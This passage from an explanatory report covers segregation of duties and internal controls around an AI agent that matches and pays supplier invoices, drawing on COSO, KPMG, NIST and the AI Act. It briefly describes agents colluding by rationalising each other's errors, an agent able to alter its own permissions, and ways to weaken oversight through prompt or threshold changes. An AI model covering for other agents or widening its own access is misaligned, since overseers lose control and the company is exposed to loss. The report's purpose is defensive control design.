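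For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people can oversee the AI, override it and stop it, but it doesn't specify how many people are needed. An agent that matches and pays supplier invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company in the example would look to accounting rules instead.

### Outputs as claims, and control of the settings

The most detailed guidance for that company is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), published in February, which covers AI agents as well as chatbots. It is not binding. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes it as help with applying the 2013 framework, not as a new framework or a complete list of controls, and Deloitte advises against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". But because many companies use COSO's framework, their auditors are likely to know the guidance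 well.

Generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so COSO says controls should treat its outputs as claims that need validation. When the agent reports "400 units received", the company should look for evidence that they arrived, such as the receiving clerk's count. COSO calls for human checking in proportion to the risk. For high-impact decisions, it suggests keeping the AI's assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

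In one of its illustrative cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The team found the omission during month-end validation, by comparing the figures with its expectations. It then added alerts for changed billing patterns and had a controller review the system's logic at each monthly close.

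COSO also says that whoever can configure an AI system should not approve or review its output. This separation has no exact counterpart among the four traditional duties. Configuration includes the prompt (the written instructions the system follows), its data sources, and any threshold at which it acts alone.

In COSO's example, an agent posts a reconciled item to the books only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Suppose a threshold of 95% sends 200 of the month's 1,000 invoices to the finance manager, while a threshold of 80% would send 50. A manager who could change the threshold could lower it to 80% and avoid reading 150 invoices. A dishonest manager could lower it just long enough for a friend's invoice to go through. COSO therefore recommends that several people approve any change to the threshold,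 that the company log the evidence for it, and that someone check a sample of postings afterwards.

The same applies to a sentence in the prompt. If someone adds the instruction "accept a signed delivery note as proof of receipt", the short delivery of 340 units no longer produces a mismatch, and the invoice never reaches the finance manager. The threshold doesn't help, because the agent could match the 400 on the note to the 400 on the bill with full confidence.

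### What evidence a company needs when it relies on the agent

COSO's guidance also distinguishes between relying on an AI system and only using one. Management relies on the AI when it depends on the output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches entries in the books to supporting documents. If managers approve the entries using only the system's output, they are relying on it. If the system suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or some of the items and documents the review, they are only using it. Auditors use the term re-performance for redoing work from the original sources without relying on the first result.

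| | Reliance | Non-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What the finance manager does | Reads the agent's report that the invoice matches, then approves | Compares the order, the count and the invoice, then approves |
| What supports the approval | The agent's output | The manager's own comparison |
| What the company should keep | The prompt, settings and model version, the reasons for choosing any sample, how staff resolved exceptions, and enough evidence that the control is well designed and works | A record of the manager's comparison and approval; COSO accepts that the company may need less evidence about the AI |

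If the company relies on the agent as a control, the evidence that it works has to meet the same standard as for any other control over financial reporting. A signature under the agent's report is not enough, because it doesn't show that the agent can match invoices correctly. The company could test the agent on past invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. COSO doesn't specify how many invoices to test. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time.

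The result applies only to the version the company tested, so the file should record the model version. In another of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from contracts. The supplier updated the software that read scanned pages, and accuracy fell. Quarterly monitoring exposed the drop, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours.

The distinction is useful because it makes a company state what its approval is based on. Its weakness is that re-performing only a sample counts as non-reliance. If the finance manager re-performs one invoice in ten, the company still has only the agent's report for the rest, and most errors go through, as they do when an owner samples a bookkeeper's work. A sample is a good test of the agent, since nine errors in a sample of 100 would be a clear warning, but it does little to correct the month's payments.

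The original sources also have to include the clerk's count, because repeating the match from the supplier's paperwork would only give 400 again.

Another risk is that companies will claim non-reliance because it requires less evidence. A manager who has already seen the agent's answer can glance at three documents, tick a box for re-performance and approve, and the record will look the same as if the manager had made a real comparison. The claim would be easier to believe if the manager had to enter the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure.

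### Separate agents in one process

KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that giving each duty to a different agent may not preserve a company's old division of duties. In its example, an orchestrator, which is an agent that assigns tasks to other agents, has one agent perform the three-way match, another investigate discrepancies and another write to the supplier, then sends the resolved case for final approval. KPMG argues that such a workflow can combine previously separate roles into a single process.

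In the example of the 400 units, the matching agent might notice that the clerk counted 340. The investigating agent might find the delivery note, decide that the clerk had miscounted, and mark the discrepancy as resolved. The finance manager would then receive a case with no open discrepancy, and a chart of permissions would still show three agents with three different jobs. KPMG warns that agents may rationalise each other's errors in this way because checking another agent's work is not part of their task.

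KPMG considers the risk greater when the agents share a model, because one flaw can then affect all of them, whereas people on a team bring different perspectives. It offers this as professional judgment and reports no test, but the research on AI checkers partly supports it. KPMG sensibly suggests that managers ask whether their agents all use one model. Using different models would not remove the risk, though, since models from different companies also share many errors.

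KPMG's other questions are easier to act on. It asks whether anyone looked for conflicts between duties before switching the workflow on, and whether each agent has its own login or shares an account. It also notes that companies whose accounting software has built-in agents often rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines a supplier's controls that affect its customers' accounts. A standard report may not cover the agents' risks, so the customer's own staff may have to carry out additional checks.

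### Whether an AI may be the second party

Of these rules, only the AI Act gives a clear answer.

| Rule | Minimum requirement | Question about an AI as the second party |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5 | Separation of the duties that the organisation identifies | Do two agents count as two roles? |
| Green Book | Controls that address the agency's risks | Can an AI checker make up for a missing second employee? |
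| US rules on financial reporting | Controls that are effective | What evidence about the AI checker will the auditor accept? |
| MaRisk, for riskier loans | Votes from two separate departments | May an AI cast a department's vote, or only prepare it? |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two human beings | None, because an AI cannot be either of them |

AC-5's requirement concerns the "duties of individuals", which suggests people. But NIST's explanation mentions dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", and a company could argue that a purchasing agent and a payment agent hold different roles. AC-5 doesn't mention software processes that act on behalf of users, although the next control in the catalogue, which limits access to what a task needs, expressly includes them.

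The purpose of AC-5 is a better guide than its wording to whether two agents count as two roles. NIST explains that separating duties reduces the risk that someone can do harm without collusion. If one department manager can instruct both agents, the manager needs no accomplice, so counting the agents as two roles would defeat that purpose. If finance controls the payment agent and the manager cannot influence it, the argument for counting it as a separate role is stronger, but finance would still need to know how many errors the agent misses.

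COSO's approach allows an AI to do part of the checking, but a person is still responsible for it. COSO lists comparing the outputs of independent models as one way to validate an AI system, and it allows either a person or software to validate changes to the system. It also asks that every AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for the results.

None of this binds a regulator or an auditor. COSO and the accounting firms wrote the 2026 guidance on relying on AI, not the Securities and Exchange Commission or the PCAOB, and in May KPMG still called AI reliance an emerging topic. The approval settings in a company's software don't bind them either, so an auditor can still ask who reviewed a code change even if GitHub counts Copilot's approval.

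Deloitte recommends that managers agree early with their internal and external auditors on what evidence will be enough. Some of that evidence is hard to recreate later. If the company replaces the finance manager with an AI checker in January and the auditor objects the following winter, the supplier may have changed the model several times by then, and nobody will be able to test the version that approved the $48,000.

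## Dividing the duties among the people around an agent

A company can decide who does what around its agent before auditors and regulators settle these questions. The agent can look up the order, match the documents and draft the payment, but people still have five duties.

| Duty | What it involves | Who does it for the 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Telling the agent what to do, and writing an acceptance test that shows whether it has succeeded | Department manager |
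| Configuring the agent | Writing its standing instructions, choosing the model and granting access to other systems | Systems administrator |
| Approving | Allowing or refusing sensitive actions | Finance manager |
| Owning the independent records | Making records that the agent cannot write to, and controlling who may correct them | Receiving clerk, for the goods count |
| Checking results | Comparing what happened with the records afterwards | Accountant |

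An acceptance test for this purchase might read "pay only for units that the warehouse has counted, at the price on the order". The department manager should write it before the agent starts, because anyone who writes it afterwards may fit it to whatever the agent produced.

### Which duties one person can combine

The five duties form ten pairs. Most of the conflicts below are versions of ones accountants already recognise. Two of the conflicts involving configuration follow from COSO's rule that whoever configures an AI system should not approve or review its output.

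| Duties | May one person hold both? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task and approval | No | A manager has the agent pay a friend's company, then approves the payment |
| Task and records | No | A manager orders 400 parts, takes 60 home and records 400 as received |
| Task and checking | No | A manager buys something nobody needs and passes the purchase as correct |
| Configuration and approval | No | An administrator rewrites the instructions so that a false invoice looks clean, then approves it |
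| Configuration and records | No | An administrator gives the agent access to the bank, has it pay a false bill and deletes the log entry |
| Configuration and checking | No | An administrator misreads the purchasing policy, builds the mistake into the instructions and finds nothing wrong with the results |
| Approval and records | No | A finance manager approves $48,000 and changes the count from 340 to 400 |
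| Approval and checking | No | A finance manager approves a false payment and passes the bank statement |
| Task and configuration | Yes, if somebody else approves changes to the agent's access | A manager could let the agent pay without approval |
| Records and checking | Yes, if the checker also uses a record that nobody in the company can alter | A bookkeeper could edit one record to match another |

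A company that follows these rules needs at least three people. The first can set tasks and configure the agent, the second can approve, and the third can keep the records and check the results. No published experiment appears to have tested this allocation as a whole.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a similar division for an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud computing systems. Standard users can ask the agent to act but cannot approve the action. Authors can write custom agents and response plans but cannot approve actions or chat with the agent. Readers, a role meant for auditors among others, can only view. Only administrators can approve actions, and they can also do everything the other roles can. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, so the same person can initially configure the agent and approve its actions unless the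 company changes the default.

Role names can also mislead. Microsoft's website stops authors from connecting the agent to a code repository, but they can still do so through another interface. A company should therefore test what each login can do, both alone and combined with logins on other systems. In the scenario that Acciarri and Sullivan describe, every agent passed its access review, and the excessive commissions were discovered only when someone manually compared them with the profit on each deal.

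### The 400 units with the duties divided

The department manager asks the agent to order 400 units and sets the acceptance test, and the agent sends the order. When the boxes arrive, the receiving clerk counts the units without seeing the expected quantity and enters 340 in the warehouse system, where the agent can read entries but not write them. The supplier's delivery note and invoice both list 400.

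Suppose the agent again relies on the delivery note and proposes to pay $48,000. It can only propose the payment, because its login cannot release money or edit suppliers' bank details. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's design for finance departments, sets the same limits. It also calls for a fixed program, independent of the agent, to match the order, the receipt and the invoice. The program finds that the quantities differ, 340 against 400, and blocks the proposal, which prevents the $7,200 overpayment before anyone has read the agent's report.

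The blocked proposal goes to the finance manager. The manager reads the order, the count and the invoice, and enters $40,800 as the amount owed before the system shows the agent's figure. The manager rejects the proposal, the supplier corrects its bill, and the agent submits a new request for $40,800, which the manager approves. At the end of the month, the accountant gets the statement directly from the bank and compares it with the ledger. The accountant also examines every payment where someone overrode a mismatch.

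The result depends on who makes a mistake.

| Who fails | What happens | Does the company save the $7,200? |
|---|---|---|
| The department manager sets a careless test, "pay when the paperwork agrees" | The agent proposes $48,000, but the program still compares the invoice with the count | Yes |
| The administrator lets the program ignore differences of up to 20% | The program passes the invoice, because 60 missing units out of 400 is only 15% | Yes, if the finance manager compares the figures |
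| The receiving clerk copies 400 from the delivery note | Every document shows 400 | No, unless somebody recounts the stock |
| The finance manager overrides the mismatch without reading | The company pays $48,000, and the accountant finds the override | Only if the supplier refunds it |
| The accountant skips the month's checks | The program has already blocked the payment | Yes, but errors elsewhere may go unnoticed |

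The clerk's mistake is the hardest to recover from. The finance manager can notice a short delivery only if the clerk has counted it, so a failure by either one is enough to let the payment through. Suppose the clerk copies the count from the paperwork for 10% of short deliveries, the manager wrongly overrides 20% of the mismatches, and the accountant finds 90% of those overrides. Out of 1,000 short deliveries, the company catches 720 before payment and 162 afterwards. It never learns of the other 118, and 100 of those come from copied counts. With these figures, a few surprise recounts in the warehouse would help more than another approver.

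The division also makes fraud harder. The department manager could now pay a friend's company for goods that never existed only if the receiving clerk entered a false count or the finance manager approved the payment without a count.

### Teams of two or three

A business with three people can separate every pair of duties that one person shouldn't hold. An office manager could set the tasks and configure the agent, the owner could approve payments and any change to the agent's access, and a bookkeeper could count deliveries and reconcile the bank account. The bookkeeper might still take home 60 of the 400 units delivered and record 340, but the supplier would dispute being paid for only 340.

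With two people, at least one pair of duties that should be separate has to go to the same person. If the bookkeeper sets the tasks and configures the agent, the owner has to count deliveries, approve payments and read the bank statement. Owners have little reason to steal from their own business, so the main danger is a mistake that nobody else notices. In a charity or a public office, where the director does not own the money, someone from outside should take over part of the checking.

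The Alaska Department of Commerce's *Segregation of Duties in a Small Office* divides the work of a two-person office between a clerk and a director. The clerk authorises invoices, writes cheques and reconciles the bank statement, while the director processes suppliers' invoices, signs the cheques and reviews the reconciliation. Each payment therefore passes through both people. If an agent took over the director's invoice processing, it would be working for the person who signs the cheques, so the clerk would still need to authorise the invoices from the original documents.

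Small teams can make up for some of the missing separation with compensating controls.

Someone who didn't handle the payments re-performs a random sample of them. COSO recommends periodically redoing automated reconciliations by hand. Uniqus Consultech suggests re-performing a sample of human approvals to check whether the approver still reads what they approve.

The owner can get confirmation from outsiders by having the bank send statements directly and asking suppliers to list unpaid bills. If a delivery is short, a haulier's record of the weight may be more useful than anything the supplier provides. Two small organisations can also check each other's work. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* mentions small units that swapped reconciliations because neither had enough staff to separate the duties.

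The bookkeeper and the owner can rotate duties by exchanging some tasks for a month. If an agent performs those tasks, the person taking over may inherit its old instructions and notice nothing unusual, so the handover should include reading those instructions and the list of systems the agent can reach.

**Enforced absence.** Rita Crundwell's thefts came to light because someone else did her work while she was away. An agent can undermine mandatory leave by continuing to carry out the absent person's instructions. Under Microsoft's roles, for example, ordinary users can create scheduled tasks. The stand-in should suspend the absent person's scheduled tasks and do the work by hand.

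The business can also switch off the agent for a few days. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent may propose findings but never approve them or close a case, and the tests, records and approvals keep working without it. In a purchasing process built this way, a person could take over for a week and see which invoices came out differently.

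The Washington State Auditor's Office warns that managers can rarely be confident in compensating controls without substantial effort and testing. Requiring the owner to review a sample of invoices every month achieves nothing if the owner signs the list without opening any of them.

### What a sample of 100 can find

If a share *p* of invoices is wrong and somebody re-performs *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

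P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of invoices are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no errors is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The sample therefore has an 87% chance of revealing at least one error, assuming the checker recognises every error. A checker who recognises only 60% of them finds fewer.

| Invoices that are wrong | Chance of finding an error, perfect checker | Chance if the checker recognises 60% |
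|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 26% |
| 1% | 63% | 45% |
| 2% | 87% | 70% |
| 5% | 99% | 95% |

The formula assumes a very large number of invoices. A small business that re-performs 100 out of 180 has a better chance of finding an error than the formula gives, because the sample covers more than half of them. If four of the 180 are wrong, a perfect checker has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

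If nobody counted the parts, a checker cannot detect a short delivery from the paperwork, however large the sample. Some of the sample should therefore be fresh deliveries, which the checker recounts before anyone uses the parts.

Even if all 100 invoices in a random sample are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. When the checker does find an error, it can help the company find others. In a month with 1,000 invoices and 20 errors, a sample of 100 contains two errors on average and misses the other 18. If the checker finds that the agent accepted a delivery note in place of a count, the company can search for every other payment made without a count. The company should also check all the largest payments, since a random sample will probably miss any particular one.

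### When everyone consults the same AI

The finance manager and the accountant might each ask the company's AI assistant whether a signed delivery note proves that the goods arrived. If the assistant wrongly says yes, both people may check the $48,000 payment and still approve it. Using assistants from different companies would help only somewhat, because their models make many of the same errors.

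Research on human forecasters suggests that seeing each other's answers leads to more shared errors than having the same training. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed the forecasts of 1,894 people in 281 teams, whose members could see each other's forecasts. Two people from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams, a modest effect. People who had received the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Because team members saw forecasts from other people, not from an AI, the figure can't show what happens when two approvers rely on the same AI.

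AI assistance can also reduce the errors that people share, because a good assistant can correct mistakes that many of them would otherwise make. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a measure of shared errors was 47.1 among people without AI and 25.7 among those who had its help while making diagnoses. But the assistant also introduces its own mistakes, and people checking an AI agent's work most need to notice those. The risk of missing them is greatest if the assistant and the agent use the same model.

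*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people. It followed 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but the general movement towards the right answer could explain this. The result isn't very reassuring, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than a busy accountant might have.

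One remedy is to let only one person see the AI's assessment. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues for this in academic journals, because two reviewers who read the same AI report may repeat its errors and miss the same problems. In the invoice example, the finance manager could use the assistant while the accountant works only from the original records.

Another remedy is to have people reach a judgment before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In the first, people received the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and another person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Berger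 and colleagues calculated these results by pairing up people from earlier studies, so nobody worked under the second arrangement.

Separate judgments were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, they were about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. A company that wants to catch the agent's errors should therefore keep the separate judgments but drop the majority vote. If the finance manager calculates $40,800 and the agent proposes $48,000, somebody should recount the parts, even if a colleague sides with the agent.

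### One administrator for the agent and its logs

A single administrator may be able to undo a careful division of duties by writing the agent's instructions, widening its access, approving its actions and removing the evidence. Microsoft's administrators, for instance, can approve actions, edit custom agents and delete conversation threads. The Washington handbook describes the same danger in accounting software, where a finance employee with administrator access can make and approve transactions and change other users' permissions. It recommends giving this access to an IT specialist with no finance duties.

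The specialist who administers an agent shouldn't also control all of its logs. The company can store copies in an account held by someone else, such as an internal auditor, and let the administrator add entries but not delete them. A small business could have its outside accountant hold the account. Whoever holds the logs needs to check them now and then, because otherwise nobody may notice for months if the administrator stops the copies from arriving.

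Changes to the agent also need a second person's approval. AWS's guidance on operating agents classes changes of model, new kinds of tools, greater autonomy and weaker safeguards as high-risk, which means both a technical lead and a business owner must approve them. Automated tests run first, so that nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails them. For the purchasing agent, the systems administrator could explain what a new instruction does, and a finance manager could judge whether it is acceptable to pay on the basis of a delivery note.

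An agent may be able to alter its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help researchers run scientific computations. The agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. That area includes the agent's own configuration, where a change could alter what it may do without approval.

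### More approvals than anyone can read

If a proper comparison takes four minutes and the finance manager has two hours a day for approvals, the manager can check 30 payments a day. If the agent submits 80 a day, the manager must delay the other 50 or approve them unread. The company can detect this overload from the length of the queue, which AWS recommends monitoring, but not from the approval rate. It could also stop the agent from submitting new requests once 30 are waiting, which would slow payments but give the manager time to check each one.

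An approval rarely shows what the approver did. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined the documentation and terms of service for four AI coding tools. The terms make users responsible for checking the tools' work, but the paper found no record in the documented systems that would show whether a user had checked it. A company can create better evidence by saving the amount the finance manager entered before seeing the agent's figure.

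Deadlines can weaken approvals too. AWS warns that people may bypass or forget a configuration change that waits several days for an absent approver. It suggests either approving low-risk changes automatically or sending them to a backup approver. Automatic approval would work poorly for payments, because a dishonest manager could wait until the approver was on holiday. In the model validation workflow, by contrast, a case stays pending if the system fails to save its approval.

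### What separation costs

Suppose counting a delivery takes ten minutes and approving its invoice takes four, at a labour cost of $40 an hour. The two checks cost $9.33 per invoice, and for 1,000 invoices a month they take 233 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If 2% of invoices contain an overpayment and the checks stop 72% of those before payment, as in the earlier illustration, they pay for themselves when the average overpayment is above about $650. The $7,200 at stake in the parts invoice easily justifies 14 minutes of work, but a $200 stationery order probably doesn't.

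This calculation leaves out frauds that the checks deter, which would lower the threshold, and the cost of delay, which would raise it. Counting adds little delay if the clerk does it when the boxes arrive, but waiting for approval can be more expensive. If the supplier offers a 2% discount for quick payment, missing the deadline on $40,800 costs $816. Using two separate judgments and a tie-breaker would add more work, since Berger and colleagues' method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

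The company can save time by letting the agent act alone when the action is small or easy to reverse. The limits below are examples.

| Action | Prior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading orders, counts and invoices | No | The records stay as they were |
| Drafting an order, a payment or a ledger entry | No | Nothing takes effect until a person or a fixed program accepts it |
| Paying an existing supplier up to $200 when the order, count and invoice agree | No, up to a monthly total | The possible loss is small |
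| Making a larger payment, or any payment with a mismatch | Yes | The company may not get the money back |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes, after someone confirms them with the supplier | One change can redirect many payments |
| Changing the agent's instructions or access | Yes, by two people | The change affects every later action |

Small payments need a monthly cap because they are hard to reverse and can add up. Without one, an agent that wrongly paid 500 invoices of $200 would cost the company $100,000. A cap of $5,000 a month limits the loss. The random sample should include these payments because nobody reviews them beforehand. They also need some evidence of delivery. For a box of stationery, that could be a quick confirmation from the employee who opened it, as long as somebody else placed the order.

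When bank details change, Uniqus Consultech adds a hold before the next payment run to give the supplier or employee time to notice a false change. It accepts that smaller companies may combine roles, but advises them to still name who owns the process, who runs the technology, who owns the controls and who challenges the results. It offers no data on how well its controls work.
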